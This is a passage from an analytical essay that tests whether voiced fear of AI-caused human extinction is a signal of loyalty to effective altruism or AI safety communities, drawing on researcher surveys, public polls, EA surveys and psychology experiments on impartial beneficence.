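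Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, the mean estimate among everyone contacted would be a bit under 2 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey and connects it with effective altruism's growing interest in AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to criticisms of her methods and says that misunderstandings have made people underrate the results.

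Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour this policy because she is worried about unemployment or cyberattacks rather than existential risk.

AI researchers in general are still much less worried than people who seek out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event began. The wording and the years were different, and people who go to such an event are probably worried already. Loyalty might explain part of the gap, but it would be harder to explain the researchers' 10 per cent that way.

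Some of the people building the most advanced systems are worried as well. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the L.A. Times, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety there, then put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A signature or a public post is weaker evidence of sincerity than a survey answer because colleagues can see it. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers tone it down for the press.

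If Coxon is right about the executives, they aren't expressing fear to please journalists. But the local version of the signalling hypothesis also predicts that people will sound more worried with colleagues than with outsiders.

### What the public thinks

Most people have no reason to care what effective altruists think of them, yet many say they are worried about AI causing human extinction. The share who say so depends a lot on the question they are asked.

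- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults on 9–13 October 2026, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.
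- Politico's poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September offered several levels of risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it and 26 per cent a moderate one.

The Quinnipiac figure of 73 per cent is so high partly because the phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even small risks. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 might well be somewhat concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. The figure is therefore not the share of Americans who think extinction is likely.

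The worry extends beyond the United States. Politico asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, and between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). People also worry about extinction from other causes. YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

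It is less clear how seriously people mean it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Some of those who expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue may think that politicians can't do anything about it, which would be consistent. Others probably answered the question and gave it no further thought. The poll was also taken before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings.

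### Could each group be pleasing its own audience?

A defender of the signalling hypothesis can reply that all of these people have somebody to please. The atomic scientists had other scientists to please, AI researchers have others in their field, and the employees who signed the letter have their colleagues. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

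Members of the public could be signalling loyalty to their political side. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now. Over the same three years of AI progress, the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

This partisan gap is roughly what would appear if people took their opinions from their own side, and President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". But it would also appear if liberals trusted AI companies less or read different news. The gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of people on the left and the same share on the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

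The larger difficulty is that defenders of the signalling hypothesis can always propose another audience. If physicists in 1955, French adults and machine learning researchers are all signalling to different people, the hypothesis is no longer about loyalty to effective altruism or to any other community. Its defenders must also explain why such different audiences all came to reward fear of extinction. The simplest explanation is that these audiences had all heard about a frightening threat.

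Much of the public may have expressed concern just because they had seen the headlines. Three of the polls came within about five weeks of Coxon's resignation, when the warnings were getting heavy news coverage. People who answered then may have been neither showing loyalty nor following an argument closely. AI researchers' answers to the 2024 survey are better evidence that concern can come from the arguments, because researchers had more chance to examine the claims and the survey came long before those headlines.

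### Whether worriers change their minds

If concern about extinction is a signal of loyalty, it should resist evidence, as Tooby's account predicts. One test is whether prominent people who worry about extinction revise their views, and especially whether they ever become less worried, because growing alarm could be either a response to bad news or a competition to look the most committed.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The group moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. A group that only wanted to look committed would have had little reason to announce that the danger was further away than it had thought.

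These revisions, however, concern timing, not the overall risk of extinction. Suppose a forecaster is certain that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will eventually arrive, and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone when it does. If she lowers the chance that it arrives within ten years from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, her estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years falls from 24 per cent to 15 per cent, but her estimate of the eventual risk stays at 30 per cent. Kokotajlo seems to have remained afraid after changing his dates, since he told Palisade that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

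Members of a group can also change their minds about a detail without seeming disloyal. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone signals loyalty, a forecaster may be free to say 2027 or 2032 as long as she doesn't say "never". The revisions show that the forecasters respond to evidence about timing, which is some reason, though not a very strong one, to expect them to respond to evidence about the risk as well.

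A change in someone's view of the danger itself would be more informative. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But this is partly about timing too, and he became more alarmed when many of his colleagues were also raising the alarm. It would be more telling if someone like Christiano had lowered his estimate of the risk after good news and then told his colleagues.

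Nuclear scientists have a better record of adjusting their concern to the evidence. Beard and Torres note that scientists quickly dismissed an early fear that nuclear weapons might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created the Doomsday Clock to show how close the world is to destroying itself, and set it at seven minutes to midnight. It stood at two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. By 1991, with the Cold War over, the *Bulletin* had moved it back to 17 minutes, even though an organisation that exists to warn people about nuclear war might have had a reason to keep them frightened.

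## Other social causes: conformity, deference, selection and money

A worry can become common in a community without anyone trying to look loyal. Members may go along with their friends because arguing is unpleasant, or they may trust colleagues who have studied the subject. The community may attract people who are already worried and lose those who aren't. Some members also earn their living by working on the problem, which may give them a financial reason to stay worried.

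### How the four causes work

Conformity can shift the estimates people give. Clara, a hypothetical newcomer, thinks the chance of extinction this century is 2 per cent, but everyone else at dinner says 20. She says "maybe 10" to avoid spending the evening defending her real estimate. After enough dinners like this, she may come to believe the answer she gives.

Conformity overlaps with signalling, since dissent is unpleasant partly because other people may take it for disloyalty. But a conformist has no reason to give a higher estimate of the risk than the people around her, while someone who wants to stand out as loyal does, because matching everyone else's estimate wouldn't set her apart. Signalling is therefore the better explanation if members keep trying to exceed each other's estimates, and conformity is better if they settle near the average.

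Clara might also move to 10 per cent because two of the people at dinner study AI for a living and she doesn't. This deference is often sensible. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study about it. If Clara is deferring to expertise, she would change her estimate just as much after reading the two researchers' work alone at home, and she wouldn't change it at all if the other guests were worried but knew no more about AI than she does. How far she *should* move depends partly on whether the researchers reached their views independently.

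Selection can make concern about extinction common in a group without changing anyone's mind. People who already fear extinction are more likely to join a group that talks about it, and people who find the talk silly are more likely to leave.

Money gives some people a reason to stay worried about existential risk and others a reason to stop, depending on what they would earn if they changed their minds. For example, a researcher who earns $120,000 at an AI safety charity and could earn $90,000 elsewhere would lose $30,000 a year by changing her mind. An engineer who turned down $400,000 at a technology company to work at the charity for the same salary as hers would gain $280,000 a year by changing his.

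### Engagement and support for longtermist causes

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveys effective altruists about which causes deserve the movement's resources. The latest results come from the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 responses. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) splits the respondents by how engaged they said they were with effective altruism, and counts those who chose either of the top two points on a five-point scale as highly engaged.

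The survey asked what percentage of the movement's resources should go to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophic risks. Highly engaged respondents said 38.9 per cent on average, and less engaged respondents said 29.7 per cent. For causes that help people in the near term, the gap was wider and reversed, with highly engaged respondents saying 29.6 per cent and less engaged respondents 45.8 per cent. Pedersen and Moss also looked at age, year of joining, ethnicity, gender and student status, and none mattered nearly as much as engagement.

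A gap of nine percentage points is real but modest. The gap seemed bigger in an earlier wave of the survey, when 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause, compared with 26 per cent of the less engaged. But that wave used a different measure, so the two results don't show that the gap has shrunk.

Several explanations predict this gap, so we can't tell from it which is right. The signalling hypothesis predicts it because deeply involved people have more to gain from the group's trust. Conformity predicts it because they spend more time with other members, and deference because they have heard more from people they trust. Money could also contribute, since more of them probably work for organisations in the field. And if the arguments for longtermism are good, people who have spent more time reading them should be more convinced.

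Even weak selection could produce the whole gap. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports an average of 35 per cent for longtermist causes across all respondents, which implies that rather more than half of them were highly engaged. In a simplified example, 350 of 1,000 members would give everything to longtermist causes and 650 would give nothing. If 220 of the 350 become highly engaged (63 per cent) and so do 350 of the 650 (54 per cent), the average is 39 per cent among the highly engaged and 30 per cent among everyone else. These averages almost exactly match the survey's, even though nobody in the example changed their mind. Respondents also rated their own engagement, so someone who shares the movement's priorities might *feel* more engaged.

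Some members do change their minds, however. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 per cent of respondents had switched causes since joining, and that 54 per cent of them had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That is about 23 per cent of all respondents, so recruiting people who were already worried can't be the full explanation. But the survey doesn't include people who switched away from existential risk and then left the movement, so it may exaggerate how much joining makes people more concerned about it.

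In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents gave AI risks a higher priority than less engaged respondents did, but the two groups rated biosecurity and nuclear security about the same. Highly engaged respondents also gave a higher priority to animal welfare, which has nothing to do with extinction. A defender of the signalling hypothesis could say that AI and animal welfare are the causes this community rewards, while someone persuaded by the arguments could say that AI is the larger risk and that animals suffer enormously.

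The respondents were also divided over longtermism. When they were asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, their answers clustered around agreement and disagreement, with fewer in between. If the whole movement put strong pressure on its members to be longtermists, and the pressure worked, there should be one cluster. There could still be pressure within smaller circles, since a member may have friends in only one camp.

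Members may also be wrong about what other members think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a separate survey in which effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. A critic objected that the pattern depends on how engaged respondents are. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, replied that nearly all of its respondents were highly engaged, and that they had expected the community to be keener on longtermist causes than it was.

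Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. It could arise if people sound more enthusiastic in public than in private, which both conformity and signalling would predict. It could also arise if the most prominent writers, whom everybody reads, are keener than the average member. The wording may also have contributed, since this survey asked how promising each cause was, and someone can call every cause promising without wanting to fund them all.

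### What members suspect about themselves

LessWrong members were already raising some of these possibilities in *Open Thread June 2010 Part 3* (2010), a general discussion page on the site. A newcomer who had been reading LessWrong for three months called it the smartest community they had found outside parts of mathematics. But it unsettled them that so many people seemed sure that LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, were doing the most important work in the world. The newcomer asked whether members believed this *because* they were members.

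One person more or less said yes, writing that "a lot of people need their clergy" and admitting, after a decade of denial, to being one of them. This person compared giving to the institute with paying a tithe to a church, and thought most people tithe for reasons other than a holy book's demands or the hope of heaven.

Another commenter tried to make the question easier to test by separating three explanations. Membership might cause agreement, agreement might cause membership, or something else might cause both. For instance, a love of science fiction could lead someone to LessWrong and also make them take dangerous AI seriously. The commenter wanted to know whether membership's effect on agreement was strong enough to push the community towards groupthink.

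The newcomer's own, kinder explanation was that LessWrong had let people connect with others like themselves, and some were so happy about this that they overrated the site's mission. This differs from all four causes above, because a grateful member isn't avoiding an argument, trusting an expert or protecting a salary. Such gratitude is close to loyalty, but it doesn't involve showing loyalty to anyone, and the member might overrate the mission just as much if nobody ever found out.

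A donor's story from the same discussion shows how deference and money can combine. The donor had asked the Singularity Institute a couple of times about splitting donations with another group, and "of course" the institute said that giving it everything would do most to reduce existential risk. An organisation would give that answer whether it honestly believed its work was the best available or only wanted the money, and the donor had nobody better informed to ask.

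Some people in the thread looked for a psychological cause, but one commenter argued that AI would eventually start improving itself, that the outcome would depend on the values of whatever was driving the process, and that almost nobody was preparing for it.

Deference didn't clearly favour worrying in 2010 either. A sceptic in the thread asked why the mainstream hardly mentioned AI if it was so dangerous. Somebody replied with a story from Bertrand Russell's autobiography, in which Russell warned the House of Lords in 1948 that nuclear weapons would spread until mutual annihilation seemed certain. His fellow Lords agreed but thought it a problem for their grandchildren. In 2010, a reader who trusted mainstream opinion would have ignored AI, while one who trusted LessWrong's best-known writers would have been alarmed. Now that many AI researchers say they are worried too, the two kinds of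 deference lead to more similar views.

Some members think that newcomers still defer too much. An EA Forum post, first drafted in December 2022, raised the concern that participants in AI safety groups may believe the risk is important without fully understanding why, or without having engaged with strong counterarguments. These participants could be conforming or deferring, and probably couldn't say which they were doing.

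### A field with its own institutions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) look at the AI safety community from the outside. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing the knowledge reinforce each other.

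The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI) and follows the forums. Then she takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading papers that the community recommends. She may have found the book convincing, but every cause in this section could also be acting on her. She joined because she already cared, she reads what trusted people suggest, her friends share the worry, and her career now depends on the subject.

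The study describes how the community holds together, but it doesn't establish how much any of these practices changed what members believe. Other academic fields, such as chemistry, also have conferences, prizes and career advice, so having them doesn't show that members hold their beliefs to please each other.

AI safety might differ from other fields in how much of its intellectual ecosystem it built for itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by creating this ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everybody ends up thinking alike. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can check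 their claims.

Concern about existential risk may also depend on whom effective altruists trust. *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, from the blog Reflective Altruism, complains that many of the movement's canonical texts are by young authors who lack the highest degree in their field. It also says that anyone can post on the EA Forum, but some voices carry more weight than others. In the 2024 survey, respondents who gave AI risks a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. They might defer to experts inside the movement instead, which would fit the blog's account, or they might have worked the question out for themselves.

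Cremer and Kemp think the wider study of existential risk has come to depend too much on a single outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines strong longtermism with the hope that technology will transform human beings and with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. The field would probably be more varied if its researchers had come from every school of philosophy. Selection is an obvious explanation, since someone who already cares about trillions of future people has a special reason to study what might prevent those people from existing.

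As a sign of this dominance, Cremer and Kemp note that two of Bostrom's papers had a combined 1,046 citations by May 2021, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, so other researchers had more time to cite them. They also say that an unrepresentative outlook isn't necessarily wrong.

Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a funder created by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. They add that the techno-utopian outlook seems to appeal to important funders. A young researcher could easily notice this and choose her topics to suit them.

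Cremer and Kemp published their criticism even though Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at a Cambridge centre that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. This shows that dissent was possible, but not how many other critics kept quiet.

### Do peers matter more than money?

Matthew Barnett thinks that people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate the influence of friends. He has a stake in the question, because he helped start an AI company, Mechanize.

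He thought the claim that money influences Yudkowsky's warnings was very weak, because Yudkowsky could easily earn $600,000 a year doing something unrelated to AI risk. He found the charge more plausible against himself, since he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does. But he said that he had criticised arguments for AI doom in hundreds of posts, messages and conversations since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He added that if he only wanted money, he could have kept quiet or started a company that advertised its concern for safety.

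He illustrated the general argument with billionaires who support higher taxes. Say a tax would cost a billionaire $50 million, and her newspaper article supporting it raises its chance of passing by one in a million. The article costs her $50 in expectation. Her friends' approval is probably worth more to her than that, so she gains by agreeing with them.

This works well for opinions about public policy, but less well for opinions that a salary depends on. The charity researcher with the $120,000 job would lose her $30,000 a year if she decided that the risk was negligible and had to leave, whether or not her opinion had any effect on the world. Yudkowsky may have excellent alternatives, but a junior researcher who has spent five years on a narrow problem may not.

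The timing of Barnett's comments is good evidence that money didn't *create* his views. It is weaker evidence about what keeps them in place, since a founder who came to believe that AI would probably kill everyone would find it painful to carry on. The same goes for Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI well before the field had much money. (A LessWrong commenter once offered to give $50 to charity if it turned out that the Singularity Institute paid him far more than similar non-profits paid their researchers.)

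Money can also skew a debate without changing the views of the people who receive it. Funders pay worried people to spend years writing about extinction, while people who think the risk is negligible mostly work on other things. A newcomer looking for the best work on the subject will then find far more of it by worried people. If she defers to what she reads, the grants will have influenced her even though she never received one.

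Money can also discourage concern about extinction. In another forum discussion, a member found it hard to trust that people in AI safety really care about it, partly because many of them work or have worked for AI companies and would profit from faster progress. The member also noticed that people who enjoy machine learning research often conclude that it is the best way to make AI safe. A Google DeepMind employee replied that many safety researchers there had entered the field because the arguments convinced them, and that anyone who just wanted enjoyable technical work could find it in many other places. If the member was right, the money in AI companies would tend to make people less worried about extinction, or at least less willing to stop building AI.

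Barnett offered no measurements to show that peers matter more than money, and his own career fits that claim poorly. He described himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed AI up. Someone whose friends largely determined his opinions would be unlikely to end up in such a small minority, unless his friends had changed. Even if Barnett is right about most people, "peer effects" could mean that they dislike arguing with their friends, trust their friends' judgement or want to look loyal.

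## Whether observers read long-term concern as loyalty

A signal of loyalty works only if the audience takes it for loyalty and treats the person better because of it. A first test of the signalling hypothesis is therefore whether observers think people who voice concern about extinction are more loyal to their friends than people who don't. If observers see no difference, the concern can't have lasted because it shows loyalty. Someone might still voice it in the mistaken hope of looking loyal, but would probably stop after noticing that it didn't work.

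Psychologists have mostly studied a related question, which is how people judge someone who helps strangers as readily as relatives. The principle behind such help, which they call impartial beneficence, holds that everyone's well-being counts equally, and longtermists extend it to people who haven't been born yet. These studies bear on existential risk only by analogy, since a person can also fear extinction for the sake of her own children.

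### Helping strangers instead of family

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 2,086 people in total. In the first, 192 people recruited online read about a woman who could help either one relative or a larger number of strangers. In one story, an engineer could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families after a flood. In the other, a grandmother could spend $2,000 she had won on her grandson's car repairs or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria.

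The second study had 953 participants, about 460 of whom read similar stories. Those readers rated another person who had said what the woman in the story should do. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Study 1: chose the relative | Study 1: chose the strangers | Study 2: chose the relative | Study 2: chose the strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 | 5.95 | 4.50 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
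| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 5.25 | 4.55 |
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 | 5.10 | 5.04 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 | 4.08 | 4.46 |

The loyalty gap was 1.61 standard deviations in the first study and 1.15 in the second, which is very large for psychology. But people didn't think the impartial person was less moral, and they thought she would make a better president.

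The second study also measured trust by letting each participant send up to 30 cents to the person they had rated. The experimenters doubled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. Participants sent an average of 18.6 cents to people who favoured the strangers and 18.5 cents to people who favoured the relative. So observers can call someone disloyal and still be willing to cooperate with them.

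The loyalty result also follows almost directly from the study design. Janet did leave her mother alone for the weekend, and Everett and colleagues analysed loyalty separately in the second study because helping a relative so obviously involves it. The ratings show that people who put strangers first seem less loyal to their families, but not whether they seem loyal to a movement that approves of what they did.

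*Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) examined the same trade-off in four studies. People thought it less acceptable to help a socially distant person when this meant not helping someone closer, even if the distant person would benefit more. They also judged the helper's relationships to be worse, and cooperated less with the helper as a result.

The trade-off between helping close and distant others seems to matter a great deal. An earlier version of *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) included a study without this trade-off, and people generally approved of helping both. Someone who says that AI may end humanity isn't refusing to help anyone. Observers are more likely to penalize a father who gives his daughter's college fund to an AI safety charity, or a friend who is always too busy working on existential risk to help people move house.

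### Observers who share the outlook

The local version of the signalling hypothesis is about what members of a community think, so the general public's reaction doesn't settle it. The closest evidence comes from *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 1,378 people in China. Participants read about a firefighter who could save either his mother or a famous peace negotiator whose work might save many other lives. They then played a game with a partner who had said whom the firefighter should save.

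In the first experiment, 530 people decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot. They put in 51 when one of their partners favoured the negotiator and 56 when that partner favoured the mother. The difference was bigger in the second experiment, a trust game with 399 people. Participants invested 4.4 of their 10 tokens in a partner who favoured the negotiator and 6.1 in one who favoured the mother. They thought the impartial partner, who favoured the negotiator, was much colder but about as competent.

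Everett and colleagues had found no penalty in their trust game. The Chinese story put a mother's life at stake, while the earlier ones involved a lonely weekend or a broken car, so the difference in results could come from the story, the country or both.

In the third experiment, 449 people also answered questions about how strongly they believed in impartial beneficence. Those who believed in it least thought the impartial partner was colder and less competent, and invested less in her. Those who believed in it most thought she was more competent and no colder. They may also have invested slightly more in her, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

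This moderately supports the local version, because an audience that agrees with an impartial person doesn't seem to punish her for being impartial. But a signal of loyalty has to bring a reward, and the only clear one here was a reputation for competence. Someone could voice concern about extinction to look clever, a social motive that has little to do with loyalty. The people who scored high were also strangers who happened to share an opinion, so there was no group to be loyal to.

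Strangers' impressions may also differ from the experience of people who know an impartial altruist well. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues asked altruists' friends and partners, who reported relationships as good as other people's. The friends and partners were also about as altruistic as the altruists. Perhaps strangers are wrong about what impartial people are like as friends, or perhaps impartial people find friends who like them that way, which is roughly what happens, on the local version, in communities that worry about extinction.

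### How a bad reputation outside could help inside

If impartial concern makes a person look like a worse friend, it is a poor way to win the trust of the general public. That is a problem for the version in which people voice concern about extinction to show loyalty to humanity. Someone who wants strangers to see her as a dependable ally would do better to visit her mother. (She could still talk about humanity's future if she wanted to be president.)

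Inside a small group, the same bad reputation might make the signal work, for the same reason ridicule can. A member who spends nearly all her time with the group has far fewer outside friendships to lose than one who may go back to her old friends.

But members of the group need dependable friends as much as anyone else. A member who has to get to hospital at three in the morning wants a friend who will drive her there, and someone who weighs her needs equally with everyone else's sounds like a bad person to call. If members conclude this, they will trust the speaker less, perhaps too little to make up for the friends she loses outside the group.

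The local version is therefore true only if members think "she would stick with us" where outsiders think "she would abandon her friends for a cause". In Xu and colleagues' third experiment, people with an impartial outlook didn't find the impartial partner cold. This gives some reason to believe that they don't draw the outsiders' conclusion, but no reason to believe that they see such a partner as loyal.

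Members might instead see her concern only as commitment to the *cause*, which could get her a job at an AI safety charity but perhaps not personal help, such as a lift to the hospital.

### What longtermists say about their own attachments

The public may be wrong to think that people who care about distant strangers care less about those close to them. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, looked at longtermists in six online survey studies with 4,032 members of the public. They counted someone as a longtermist if they scored at least 75 out of 100 on a scale of longtermist beliefs when asked about people 1,000 years from now, and at least as high when asked about more distant futures.

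In the largest study, 302 of the 1,166 participants met this standard. On a five-point scale, they felt closer than the other participants did to people in their community (3.74 against 3.36, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations) and to other Americans (3.52 against 3.16, or 0.43 standard deviations). The gap was biggest for humanity as a whole (3.67 against 3.03, or 0.82 standard deviations). Longtermists also gave more moral weight to outsiders and to nature in the present.

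These results make it hard to argue that longtermists care about the future because they feel detached from the people around them. But some of the difference may come from survey habits, since someone who rates future generations highly may rate everything highly. People also never had to choose between present and future welfare on this scale, so someone with a high score could still put her family first.

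Such views are fairly common. In an earlier study, the same researchers classed 23.5 per cent of Americans as longtermists on this scale. In later surveys, which measured concern for future generations directly, roughly 20 per cent of participants cared strongly about all future generations, and about equally for each. Most of these people presumably don't belong to any longtermist community and had nobody to impress with their answers. This suggests that people can hold longtermist beliefs without a group to reward them, although answering a survey is much easier than changing career.

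Other research also suggests that impartial people care about those close to them. In *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues found in three preregistered studies of 1,716 Americans that people who endorsed impartial beneficence expressed more concern for others overall and spread it more evenly. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* describes earlier research in which observers thought less of people who acted impartially because those people seemed to lack empathy, but it reports that people who believe in impartial beneficence tend to have greater empathic concern.

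### Effective altruists and kidney donors

Effective altruists fit the public's suspicions somewhat better. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar members of the public. The effective altruists valued family loyalty less than either of the other groups did. They also expressed less moral concern for friends and family, and more concern than the public for all the other kinds of people they were asked about.

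On a measure of group loyalty, the organ donors scored higher than both other groups, while the effective altruists scored about the same as the public. If people joined effective altruism mainly out of loyalty, its members would probably value group loyalty more than most people do. Their score is only weak evidence against the signalling hypothesis, though, because someone who doesn't think loyalty is especially important may still want to look loyal.

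Among the effective altruists, those who valued group loyalty more were also keener on helping people impartially. The same link appeared among the organ donors and the general public, who weren't in a movement that rewards impartiality. A defender of the signalling hypothesis could say that the most loyal effective altruists profess their group's creed most strongly, but that wouldn't explain the link in the other two groups. Law and colleagues think some people may be loyal to a very large group, such as all of humanity. They also suggest testing whether some people help distant strangers to gain a reputation for being trustworthy. Their data are correlational, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

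The result most suggestive of signalling is that effective altruists agreed more than the public did, by 0.96 standard deviations, that it can be right to harm a few people to benefit many. This idea contradicts the movement's founding texts. Law and colleagues suggest that some members may endorse it to signal a consequentialist identity, without intending to act on it.

Willingness to kill one person to save several would make a good signal of loyalty, because outsiders dislike it. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) found in five studies that people prefer and trust partners who make deontological judgements, such as refusing to kill in that case. But other members of the movement don't see a person's answers to a research questionnaire, so anyone who was signalling there was doing it out of habit, or for the researchers or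 themselves.

### A direct test

None of these studies asked anyone to judge a person who worries about extinction. *Do children interpret costs as signals of commitment to groups?* (Gerdin and Dunham, 2022) offers a useful model for an experiment that would. In that study, 69 adults heard about two children who each gave up a toy to join a group called the Zarpies. One child gave up her only toy, and the other gave up one of her four. Most adults thought the first child was keener to be a Zarpie and expected an existing Zarpie to trust her more.

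They also said they would trust her more themselves. Gerdin and Dunham call this a "global" signal, meaning that it also impresses people outside the group. A "local" signal would impress only the Zarpies.

To test whether concern about extinction is either kind of signal, researchers could write a profile of Maya, a 29-year-old engineer who has gone to an effective altruism group for two years and usually stays to put away the chairs. In one version, she says that preventing human extinction is among the most important things anyone can do. The other version is identical except that she doesn't mention extinction. Members of the movement and outsiders would each read one version, chosen at random, and rate how loyal Maya is to the group, to her friends and to humanity.

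Suppose members rate her loyalty to the group at 5.6 if she mentions extinction and 4.8 if she doesn't, while outsiders rate it at 4.3 and 4.4. Mentioning extinction then raises her rating by 0.8 among members and lowers it by 0.1 among outsiders, as the local version predicts. If she is signalling loyalty to humanity, outsiders should rate her as more loyal to humanity when she mentions extinction, and trust her more.

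Members might also rate Maya highly just because they agree with her. The nine- and ten-year-olds in Gerdin and Dunham's experiment thought the child who gave away her only toy was also better at school. The researchers should therefore ask members about unrelated traits, such as whether Maya is punctual or good at cooking. If mentioning extinction improves these ratings as much as her loyalty rating, the higher loyalty rating only shows that members like her.

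A third version of the profile, in which Maya talks about malaria nets, would show whether raters see concern about extinction as a stronger sign of loyalty than concern about another approved cause. The raters should also play a trust game with a real person who holds Maya's views, because Everett and colleagues' participants entrusted money to people they had called disloyal.

If members didn't think Maya was more loyal or trust her more when she mentioned extinction, that would be strong evidence against the local version. If they did, that still wouldn't show why real people voice the concern, because members could see her fear as a sign of loyalty even if it came entirely from reading about AI.

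The main practical difficulty is finding enough members. An experiment with two versions of the profile would need about 350 people in each of its four groups to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between members' and outsiders' reactions. Two of those groups would be members, so it would need about 700 effective altruists, more than a third of the number who responded to Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey. Showing everyone both versions would require fewer people, but many would guess what the experiment was about.

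## Whether private conduct matches stated concern

Even if a community treats fear of extinction as a sign of loyalty, many of those who voice it may simply be afraid. One way to find out is to look at what they do in private. Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices, as opposed to their words, suggest about their values or beliefs. Someone who talks about extinction only to look loyal should do little about it when nobody is watching, while someone who is sincere should act on it whether or not anyone is watching.

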